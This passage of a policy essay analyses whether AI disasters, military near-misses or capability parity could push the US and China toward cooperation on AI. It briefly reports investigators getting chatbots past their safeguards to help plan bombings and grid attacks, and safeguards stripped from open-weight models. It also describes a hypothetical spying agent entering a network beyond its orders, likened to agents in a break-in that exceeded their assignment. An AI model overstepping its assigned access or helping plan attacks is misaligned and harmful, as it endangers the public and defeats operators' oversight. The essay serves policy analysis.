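Access limits still fail to stop some dangerous requests. In November, Meyer (2026) reported in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. Police and courts have handled the real cases as crimes, and none seems to have changed how Washington and Beijing deal with each other. An attack would probably have to be far larger, or depend on AI far more clearly, to move the two governments toward cooperation.

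### RAND's Viral Uplift exercise

RAND simulated a larger disaster in a companion to its Robot Insurgency exercise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus that AI helped to create is released by accident and causes a pandemic. Several states and non-state groups then race to acquire similar weapons.

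A successful AI-assisted attack would show other groups that the method works. It could also persuade governments to study the kind of weapon used, if only to defend against it. The United States and China might then each mistake the other's defensive research for a weapons programme.

Players in the Viral Uplift exercise disagreed about whether AI multiplies existing biological threats or changes them altogether, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. According to a short digest of the exercise, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), containing advanced AI looked infeasible, and players consistently preferred to build resilience, for example by expanding medical countermeasures.

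RAND's list of key findings includes no decision about China, but the players' dispute over models and attackers is relevant to whether the two countries would cooperate. Restricting American models would achieve little if attackers could download Chinese ones, so that policy requires Beijing's cooperation. Pursuing a particular group requires it only if the group has people, money or suppliers in China. Vaccines and disease surveillance work without any agreement, and a government that puts most of its effort into them may feel less need for one. In Robot Insurgency, players who suspected terrorists wanted a coalition that included China, but they were responding to a cyberattack, whereas a pandemic would revive the quarrel over COVID-19.

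### Two past shocks

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Five months later al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States. The next day China voted for a UN Security Council resolution condemning the attacks. It then supported the American campaign in Afghanistan diplomatically, let the FBI open an office in Beijing, and agreed in 2003 to let American customs officers help screen cargo at Chinese ports.

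China also wanted something in return. Beijing blamed attacks in Xinjiang on a Uyghur group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, and in 2002 the United States designated the group a terrorist organisation. The two governments never agreed on who else was a terrorist. The United States refused to send 22 Uyghur men held at Guantánamo Bay to China because it feared that China would mistreat them, and Beijing objected when other countries took them in. The United States revoked the group's designation in 2020.

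Cooperation on nuclear security came later and lasted longer. The United States started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and China's president attended all four between 2010 and 2016. The two countries opened a training centre in Beijing. They also helped convert Chinese-built research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria to safer fuel, and the weapons-grade uranium went back to China. This cooperation is probably the best precedent for an agreement on AI misuse, because two rivals kept a dangerous capability from others without limiting their own arsenals.

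COVID-19 moved the United States and China away from cooperation. In January 2020 Trump publicly thanked Xi for China's efforts against the virus. By mid-March a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, and Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". The pandemic killed millions of people, including more than a million Americans, and the two governments still disagree about where the virus came from. In 2025 the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, with low confidence. A few months later a Chinese government paper suggested that the virus might have appeared first in the United States.

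The accusation has since spread from public health into security policy. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an argument by the biodefence specialist Robert Kadlec that the pandemic began with a laboratory escape. Kadlec treats the escape as a security risk linked to the Chinese state, and emphasises the Chinese military's part in coronavirus vaccine research. An American official who accepts this view would suspect China from the start of the next outbreak.

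The contrast between these shocks weakens the claim that being common targets brings rivals together. The September 11 attacks struck only the United States, and China helped. COVID-19 struck both countries, and they blamed each other. Three other differences seem to have mattered more:

- **A common enemy.** Al-Qaeda threatened governments that China also wanted to protect, and Beijing could connect it to its own fight in Xinjiang. A virus has no leaders to capture.
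- **Agreed attribution.** China did not seriously dispute who had carried out the 2001 attacks.
- **No suspicion of the other side.** Nobody in Washington thought that China had helped the hijackers, whereas in 2020 each government accused the other of causing the disaster or hiding its origins.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 supports the idea that blame matters. American and Chinese health workers both went to West Africa, and their governments cooperated against a disease that neither could blame on the other. Still, a few cases can't prove much. China was weaker in 2001 and was about to join the World Trade Organization, so it had other reasons to please Washington. By 2020 the two countries had already fought a trade war. The rivalry in 2026 looks more like that of 2020 than that of 2001, which makes early agreement about who carried out the attack even more important.

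### An attack using an open-weight model

Suppose that an extremist group downloads an open-weight model made in China, removes its safeguards, and uses it to help spread a known disease in an American city. Thousands of people die. The group admits responsibility, and investigators find the model on its computers. The United States and China have a common enemy and agree on who carried out the attack, as they did after September 11, 2001. But Americans also have a reason to blame China, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

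Washington would probably respond first by banning Chinese models and punishing the developer. It might argue that the developer released the model without testing it properly, or that Beijing had promoted open release to win customers abroad. Beijing could answer that the attackers were to blame, that a model is a general-purpose tool, and that American companies also release open models. If the developer had trained its model on the outputs of an American one, each side could trace the dangerous knowledge to the other.

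An American ban would not solve the problem, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded and attackers would ignore import rules. Joint limits could reduce the danger only from later models, so the two governments would have to focus on the models their companies were about to release rather than the one used in the attack.

Both governments officially favour open models, which would make it awkward for either to condemn the release itself. In 2024 a report by the Biden administration recommended no restrictions on such models, and the United States still has none. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and praised open models for their "geostrategic value". Chinese companies publish theirs to get them built into technology at home and abroad. Beijing would probably resist pressure to give them up, but MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries could work together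 to make open models safer, which remains an unsolved technical problem.

Some technical limits would leave most of China's strategy intact. Developers could remove dangerous biological data from an open model's training data. AISI tested this filtering on open protein models and found it effective and selective, but further training might restore what the filter had removed. Governments could also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders and customers, which would affect attackers whatever model they used. Singer thinks that some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, will have to be global, and that the United States and China would have to lay the groundwork.

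Even cooperation on tests carries a risk, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains knowledge about making weapons. Singer would therefore exclude from any exchange the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into their models, but investigators would want those details after an attack.

The facts of the case would push the governments one way or the other:

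| Fact about the attack | Pushes toward joint limits | Pushes toward blame |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | American and Chinese open models would have helped equally | Only the model that the group used would have helped |
| The developer's conduct | It tested the model carefully and published the results | It ignored warnings or skipped the tests |
| The developer's government | It opens the company's records to investigators at once | It denies any connection and stops the company from talking |
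| The attackers | They threaten both countries | They have ties to one government or live under its protection |
| The victims | People die in both countries | People die only in the country that did not make the model |

How the model compares with others is probably the most useful fact to establish, because scientists in both countries could run the same test on models from each. But if only the Chinese model gave that help, careful testing could make relations worse.

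Reversing the countries is a fair check on any proposed rule. If attackers used an American open model to kill thousands of people in Shanghai, Washington would probably not accept that the United States was responsible, or hand over the developer's records to Chinese investigators. If Washington would reject a rule in that case, it has little chance of persuading Beijing to accept the same rule after an attack on Americans with a Chinese model.

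There may not be much time to settle such rules before an attack. In cybersecurity, AISI found that the open Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available to download between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that the gap does not show whether open models will match the recent jumps in capability that began with Mythos, so it could take longer. Once they do, neither government will be able to control who uses that level of capability, and after an attack they would be arguing mainly about defences and what to release next.

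## A near-miss in military AI and the pledges on human control

A military near-miss would make the United States and China afraid of each other's armed forces, whereas an attack by extremists would at least give them a common enemy. But a near-miss is the least harmful warning available, because leaders can learn how close they came to war without fighting one. How much they learn depends on what each government can find out afterwards, and that varies a lot with the kind of near-miss.

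### Three ways a near-miss could happen

Automated missile detection systems have produced false warnings since they were first used. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American command that watches for missile attacks showed a huge Soviet launch because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, called it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles.

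An AI version might begin with software that combines satellite and radar data for Chinese commanders. During a crisis over Taiwan, the software identifies an ordinary American space launch as a missile attack and rates the finding 97% certain. The commanders have minutes to respond, so they order mobile missile launchers to leave their bases. Then the radars detect no missile, and the launchers return to base. American satellites might show the launchers dispersing for no apparent reason, and American commanders might put their own forces on alert. Later, both governments could agree that nobody had attacked and that the launchers had moved. They could agree on the cause only if China admitted that its warning system had failed, and that admission might help the Pentagon work out how to fool the system.

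A drone that acted outside its orders would leave more evidence. For example, jamming might cut off an armed Chinese drone near Taiwan from its operators. The drone might then fall back on its rules for self-defence, class an American navy helicopter as a threat, and fire a missile that misses. The helicopter's crew would see the missile, but the Chinese operators might see only a lost connection and, later, that the drone had returned with a missile missing. Both sides would have radar tracks and recordings, so they could probably agree within days on when and where the drone had fired, and at what.

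Washington and Beijing would argue about intent. If China called the shot a malfunction, Washington could not easily rule out that Beijing had ordered it and then disowned the order. China might prefer to call it a deliberate warning, because admitting that it had lost control of a weapon would be more embarrassing. The drone might also belong to neither country. At a Chinese press conference on 26 November, a journalist mentioned Taiwanese media reports of plans to build 1,320 explosive sea drones by the end of 2031 (China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026).

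In the third kind of near-miss, one side mistakes spying for the start of an attack. An American AI agent has orders to copy files from a Chinese military supply network. It finds a password to a neighbouring network and enters that too, much as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in went beyond their assignment. The second network also carries orders to missile units. Chinese defenders who discover the intruder cannot tell whether it is there to read messages or to block them, because both begin with the same access. If American aircraft carriers are heading towards Taiwan that week, the defenders may conclude that the United States is about to cut China's communications and strike. American officials may believe the operation is succeeding and not know that the agent has left its assigned network.

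The two governments would probably agree on very little after such an incident. To agree on more, Washington would have to admit to spying and hand over records that reveal its hacking methods, and Beijing would have to say which network the agent had entered and how it had detected the intrusion.

The drone's missile is therefore probably the near-miss least likely to lead straight to nuclear war, though it is the one the two sides could most easily reconstruct. A false warning or an intruder in a command network could be far more dangerous, but one side would hold most of the evidence.

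### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

The United States and China made their first pledge on military AI when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. In the American readout, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's readout included the nuclear pledge in nearly identical terms. China had not made such a statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

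Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained its importance to reporters that day, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. He saw a simple principle as a place to start. He called this work nuclear risk reduction, which covers all the practices that help to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, and distinguished it from arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it puts them. He hoped for further steps but did not predict any.

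The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it leaves a good deal out:

- **Early warning.** A leader who orders a launch because of an AI system's false alarm has kept human control over the decision.
- **Targeting.** Software could choose the targets and draw up the options, leaving a person to approve one of them.
- **Conventional forces.** The call for prudence applies to all military AI, but the pledge on human control does not cover drones, ships or cyber operations.
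- **Verification.** Neither government offered to show the other how its launch procedures work, and an outsider could hardly check what software a command post runs.

None of the three near-misses described above would have broken the pledge. The Biden administration's own nuclear policy was broader. In its 2022 review, the administration promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing" or carrying out the president's decision, which would at least cover early warning.

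No crisis preceded the Lima statement. None was needed if, as MacCarthy and Schonander explain, each side already thought the policy wise. But Beijing did have to change what it would say in public. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently declined to join a declaration in Seoul on AI and nuclear launches. Asked whether the Chinese position had moved, he said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." The end of Biden's term may have helped by giving both sides a deadline. NHPR describes Biden as trying to cement his gains with Xi before Trump took over.

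Two rivals can evidently agree on a principle without a trigger event, at least when neither has to do anything new. So if Washington and Beijing responded to a future near-miss with another statement of principle, an ordinary summit might have produced the same result. Agreement on a limit that one of the two militaries had argued against would be much better evidence that the near-miss had changed something.

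### From Lima to Shenzhen

When a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the statement, he answered, "No, obviously not." In December 2024 Congress applied the principle to the United States in the annual defence act, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The two governments do not appear to have jointly added to the pledge until 2026.

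Military talks picked up that autumn. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels for managing a crisis (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Neither government's account of the meeting mentions AI or the signing of the crisis communication memorandum promised in September.

When Bessent told CNBC on 20 November about the Shenzhen agreement on military AI, he described it in two ways, as AsiaOne quotes him, and neither matches what China published:

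| Source of the pledge | What people must have | Decisions covered | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024 | Control | Using nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's first description | Involvement | "Any military decisions" that AI makes, with no autonomy for "major military actions" | The United States |
| Shenzhen, Bessent's second description | Involvement | Launching a "major military operation" | The United States |
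| Shenzhen, Chinese readout | Control | None in particular; AI in general | China |

The differences are large. Taken literally, a rule for "any military decisions" would forbid the automatic guns that both navies carry to shoot down incoming missiles, because those guns must fire faster than a person could approve. Neither navy is likely to give them up, so the narrower version is probably closer to what the presidents meant. But a rule for "major" operations would not cover a single drone firing at a helicopter, even though that could start a war. "Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since an officer who spends two seconds approving a machine's choice of target is involved in the decision but may not control it.

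China has not clearly confirmed either version. Xinhua's readout does not mention military decisions. A week after the meeting, a journalist asked China's defence ministry whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary in light of it. According to the ministry's transcript, the spokesperson, Chen Xi, replied that relations between the two militaries were generally stable and that China would help to put the presidents' consensus into practice, but did not mention AI in that answer. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

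The Shenzhen understanding is therefore best treated as one side's report of a conversation. Xi may have agreed to it in person but left it out of the summary, or Bessent, who runs the Treasury and has no authority over the armed forces, may have reported a general remark by Xi as a firmer promise. Neither government has published a joint text that would settle the matter.

If China confirms the understanding, it will extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons for the first time. But both militaries could probably endorse a human role in major operations without changing anything they plan to build. American military policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that permits autonomous weapons. China has said since 2018 that it wants to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, for example as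 weapons that nobody can switch off once started, that hardly any real weapon would qualify.

### Why Cuba led to restraint

The best-known near-miss led two rivals to limit themselves. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and considered an invasion. On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, and its captain considered firing. Neither Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered the shooting, the stray flight or a torpedo attack, and what their forces did without orders helped bring them close to war.

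They also had trouble communicating. One of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, and the Soviet government broadcast its final offer on the radio to save time. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up the hotline, a direct link between their capitals that used teletype machines (printers that exchange typed messages) rather than telephones. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

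The hotline was a means of communication and limited nobody's weapons. The treaty was real restraint, because both countries had been testing in the atmosphere and would have gone on. Several things made it possible:

- Both leaders had been frightened by the same danger, and each knew that the other had been.
- The treaty asked both countries to give up the same thing.
- Each side could detect most forbidden tests from outside, so it did not need inspectors on the other's territory. The two had failed to agree on inspections for a ban on underground tests, so they left those tests out.
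- Diplomats had a proposal ready. They had been negotiating over tests since 1958, and the United States and Britain had put forward a draft of a partial ban two months before the crisis.
- Many people already wanted the tests to stop, because they feared radioactive fallout.

The crisis led both governments to accept a limit on their arms race and to compete harder outside it. They continued testing underground, and the Soviet Union, which had backed down partly because it had fewer missiles, built many more.

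### Why the EP-3 and the balloon led to little

The near-misses between the United States and China have been smaller and have changed less. In January 1998 the two countries signed a maritime consultation agreement that committed their militaries to regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. The 1998 agreement didn't help that day because it provided for meetings but included no emergency procedure.

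The two governments never agreed on the cause of the collision. China said the EP-3 had turned into the fighter, while the United States said the fighter had flown too close. To get its crew back, the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing, but it did not accept responsibility for the collision. American surveillance flights near China resumed within weeks.

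The balloon affair of 2023 was barely a near-miss, since nobody came close to war, but it was a good test of whether the American and Chinese defence ministers would speak in a crisis. On 4 February, minutes after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two ministers, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The American secretary of state had already postponed a visit to Beijing, and relations stayed poor for months.

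The United States and China already had the equipment for the call, having agreed on a direct line between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks, including the maritime consultations. Biden and Xi met at Woodside 15 months later and agreed to restore military contacts.

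China's reluctance to answer is partly a matter of policy. American officials want to talk during a crisis to keep it from getting worse. Chinese officials have often argued that the real problem is American forces operating so close to China, and that a reliable hotline would make it safer for those forces to continue. They have compared a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver. Chinese officers may also have little authority to discuss an incident until the Party leadership has decided what to say, which takes longer than a crisis allows. Refusing to talk is also a way to show displeasure, so China is most likely to cut contact when the United States most wants it.

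These cases lacked most of what had made the test ban possible. Neither president thought nuclear war had been close. The two sides disputed the facts, and no limit was ready to sign. Above all, only one side would have had to give something up. After Hainan, the obvious way to prevent another collision was for the United States to stop flying near China, and China had no similar flights off California to give up.

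The two militaries did not agree on rules for safe encounters between their ships and aircraft until 2014. Those rules have lasted, and at talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers reviewed how well both sides had followed them (Global Times, *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks*, 2026). The talks overlapped with the Shenzhen summit, which suggests that routine contact is possible while relations are good. The crisis communication group has met less regularly. The Pentagon calls its talks annual, but the session in early November was only the fourth (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026), and the first took place in 2020. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face a crisis over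 AI. The record of unanswered calls supports their argument, although the habit would not be enough if China broke it whenever it was angry.

A drone incident near Taiwan would probably end like the Hainan incident. It would happen close to China, each side would accuse the other of provoking it, and the simplest remedy would be for American forces to leave. If one country found the other's AI agent in its command network, the simplest remedy would be to stop spying, which neither government wants to do. A false nuclear warning comes closest to the conditions of 1962. Both countries have warning systems that could fail, and both could accept the same limit, such as a rule that no commander may act on an automated warning until a second, independent sensor has confirmed it. But a breach of that rule, unlike a nuclear test, would be undetectable from outside.

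### The objection that people are the danger

Some specialists think the debate over AI and nuclear weapons focuses on the wrong problem. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in the online magazine AI Frontiers, accepts that AI is making war more likely but argues that no government will let it decide to launch nuclear weapons. Language models used nuclear weapons 95% of the time in crises simulated by King's College London, but according to the commentary, such experiments give the models a role that no leader would.

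The case is mainly political. A president would not give up the most important decision of a lifetime, and the public would not accept it. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, Xi holds the authority to launch as chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. There is also little military need. Conventional forces want AI to find moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose long ago. On this view, Biden and Xi found the Lima pledge easy to make because it ruled out something neither would have considered.

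The commentary argues that the danger lies in AI's effects on people. AI intensifies an arms race in which each side fears falling permanently behind. It also adds to confusion through faked evidence, faulty analysis and leaders' overconfidence in weapons they do not understand. In addition, it helps guide hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre around radar. These missiles could cut the time leaders have to check a warning and decide how to respond from the usual 15 to 30 minutes or so to less than 10. The commentary would therefore prioritise limiting such missiles over what it considers symbolic pledges about AI.

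This criticism of the Lima statement is mostly right, but it does not weaken the case that a near-miss could trigger cooperation. None of the three examples above depends on a government giving AI the authority to launch. In each, a machine misleads people or acts without them, and people then have to decide whether to fight.

Human and machine causes are also hard to separate. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. That disaster supports the commentary. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet after its software classified the jet as an incoming missile. The crew could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and trusted the system. Humans were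 in control in both cases, so a rule requiring human control would not have prevented either disaster.

Soviet history gives some reason not to treat automated launch as unthinkable. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Once switched on in a crisis, it would check for signs of nuclear explosions and test whether it could still reach the high command. If it could not, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners considered leaving out the officers but decided against it. That decision fits the commentary's view of how leaders behave, but the planners took the idea seriously because they feared losing the chance to retaliate. A country that expected a missile to arrive in five minutes might have the same fear, so the Lima pledge may be worth more in future than it is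 now, which was roughly Sullivan's argument.

The dispute would affect what governments did after a near-miss. The remedy would be better training if investigators blamed an officer, but some limit on the software's use if they blamed the software. Both militaries would have reason to prefer the first explanation, since an officer is much easier to replace than a warning system. A near-miss caused by AI might therefore be recorded as human error and lead to no restraint on AI.

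The commentary's remedy, a limit on hypersonic weapons, would be easier to verify than a limit on AI in command posts, because inspectors can count missiles but not software. However, both countries have invested heavily in these weapons, and China values them partly as a way past American missile defences. Either country would probably need a bigger scare to give them up than it needed to make the Lima pledge.

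### Near-misses that stay secret

A government can respond only to a near-miss that it knows about. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's false alarm secret, and the public heard of it only in the 1990s. In 1962, American officials did not know that the submarine under their ships had a nuclear torpedo. The argument on board became widely known 40 years later, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Militaries have practical reasons for hiding such events. Disclosing how a warning system failed would help an enemy exploit the fault, and disclosing the other side's mistake could reveal the spy satellite or tapped line that detected it. Officers also fear for their careers, so a commander may not even report the event to the national government. If a person corrects the machine's error in time, the staff may log the event as a routine fault because nothing happened.

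Errors made by AI may also be harder to explain. Technicians traced the false alarm of 1979 to exercise data, but the makers of a modern AI system may be unable to say why it classified a rocket as an attack. A military that doesn't understand an error will struggle to explain it to a rival, and the rival may take a vague explanation for a lie.

Sometimes the other side does find out about a false alarm. The American press reported the 1979 alarm within days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Jimmy Carter to complain of the danger. Washington rejected the complaint. Inside the State Department, the Soviet specialist Marshall Shulman warned that false alerts were not rare and said the complacency about them disturbed him. Neither government seriously disputed the basic facts, yet no new agreement followed. Relations were already deteriorating, and Soviet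 troops invaded Afghanistan the next month.

Hiding a near-miss from the public does less harm to an agreement than hiding it from the rival. Kennedy settled the Cuban missile crisis partly by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, on condition that Moscow kept the promise secret. He might not have been able to make that concession publicly. But people who don't know about a near-miss will not press for limits the way people who feared fallout did before the test ban.

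When only one government knows about a near-miss, it becomes more afraid of an accident but its rival does not. In the simple model of the race, that is not enough to make restraint rational for either side. The government that knows may quietly fix its own system and leave its rival to make the same mistake. It could instead tell its rival privately through a military channel, but it would be admitting a weakness and could not be sure of learning anything in return.

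A government is probably most likely to make that admission when the other side has already seen part of the event and may think something worse happened. In the false warning example, China would have little reason to mention its faulty software if nobody had noticed the launchers move. If the movement had put American bombers on alert, explaining it would be embarrassing but safer than staying silent.

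## Parity that removes the hope of a decisive lead

Unlike misalignment, misuse and military accidents, which make the AI race look more dangerous, parity would make winning it look less valuable. This could happen without any disaster, but people disagree about whether two evenly matched rivals would relax or race harder.

### Why parity might make restraint cheaper

A state that takes large risks to win a decisive lead needs that lead to last, because using it takes time. Suppose the United States builds a model that can design much better weapons. Engineers still have to test the weapons, factories have to make them, and soldiers have to learn to use them. If that takes two years and China builds a comparable model after nine months, Chinese engineers will be well into their own programme before American forces have the new weapons. The United States would be ahead for a while, but never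 by enough to leave China helpless.

A government that expected any lead to end this way would give up less by accepting a limit, but racing would be just as dangerous and expensive as before. Mutual restraint could then become the better choice, as it does in the worked example when the prize for racing alone shrinks.

Parity removes only one motive for racing, the hope of a decisive lead. Both countries would still race for fear of being left behind, unless a lead were of little use to whoever held it.

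RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to AGI. No single model would decide such a contest, but neither country would have much reason to cap development, since both want better AI to spread.

### Parity in models, chips, military use and sabotage

The two countries could be level in one respect and far apart in another. Parity between their best models is the easiest kind to track, because companies publish test scores, but a single model release can end it.

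Computing power changes more slowly because chip factories take years to build. It determines how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many copies of a model a country can put to work. Two countries with equally good models are not level if one can run ten times as many copies. Parity in chips would therefore be much better evidence that parity in models would last.

Military parity depends on what each side could still do to the other once both have used their best AI. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, against about 3,700 in the American stockpile, but either country could destroy the other's cities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, supports James Fearon's view that such deterrence would be hard to overcome even with advanced AI. A state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside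 networks, and an attacker would have to disable the whole arsenal before the victim noticed and responded. If that is right, the two countries already have parity where it matters most, despite the gap between their AI models.

The two countries might also be equally able to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutually assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that saw its rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the project, first through covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Knowing this, neither state would make such a bid.

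*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines MAIM for RAND. As proposed, MAIM would punish research, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Each side would have to decide whether the other's training run was a bid for dominance or a commercial model. The threat also works only if the rival notices the bid in time. IAPS thinks China probably would if the decisive advances took months or years, but accepts that it might miss a sudden breakthrough.

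Mutual vulnerability to sabotage could make a lead harder to keep, but it also increases the risk of a preventive attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers an approach based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### How far apart the two countries are in late 2026

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites two of the smallest, from Stanford University's annual AI Index and from Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research service. The largest come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines many tests into one index, which it rebuilt in October. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested the hacking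 ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Measure | Time in 2026 | How far the best Chinese model trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, in China Daily | March | 2.7% |
| CAISI, testing DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | May | About 9% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, hacking only | July | 17 steps of a 32-step attack, against 28.5 for the best American models |
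| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | After a September release | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis, old index | Late October | 3 points |
| Artificial Analysis, new index | Late October | 12 points |

The two October figures from Artificial Analysis are for the same Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the same week, but on different tests. Kimi scored 55 on the old index and ranked fourth in the world. The new index has harder coding and science tasks, and 60% of it relies on private questions or answers that developers cannot have trained on.

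The gap has since widened for a different reason. American companies released new models in November, and by early December the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 to Kimi's 47, according to the Chinese entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Kimi ranked twelfth, 18 points behind. In December, EconoTimes reported a gap of 11 to 12 points, which matches Kimi's distance from October's leaders rather than from the newest models.

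Developers' own tests tend to make their models look better than they are. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it published 35 benchmark results. Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week later, the joint British and American test found that K3 could not take full control of a target program in any of 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. Both results can be true, since K3 was close to the best models on many common tasks but far behind them at hacking, which matters more to a defence ministry.

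Release dates also distort comparisons between American and Chinese models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?") (She Zongming, 2026) notes that Chinese companies released only small, cheap models between late July and late October, while American companies released a series of flagships. Anyone measuring in early October would have compared new American flagships with Chinese ones from the summer. Public tests also miss models that companies keep to themselves or share only with selected users.

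Estimates in months are easier to interpret than points or percentages, but they disagree too. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023. It also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had narrowed to two or three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

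Chinese models appear to be about four to nine months behind American ones, with the smaller gap on everyday work and the larger one on the hardest tasks. They are close to parity but have not reached it, and the gap has recently widened.

China is further behind in computing power. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that Epoch AI identified in 2025, and China had about 15%. The data covered only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers, so the true shares could be quite different. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that China had built a lot of computing capacity but that its chips used incompatible software, which slowed developers down. The shortage of computing power may already be delaying Chinese models. EconoTimes reported in November that Z.ai's next flagship, expected that month, might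 not appear until 2027, and that the time between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to a year or more.

Each government can cite an estimate of the gap that suits it. A Chinese state newspaper reported a gap of 3% in the same year that an American government body reported one of eight months. Restraint based on parity would require officials on both sides to agree that the two countries are level, and they could disagree if they rely on their own side's figures.

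### Whether a small gap would stay small

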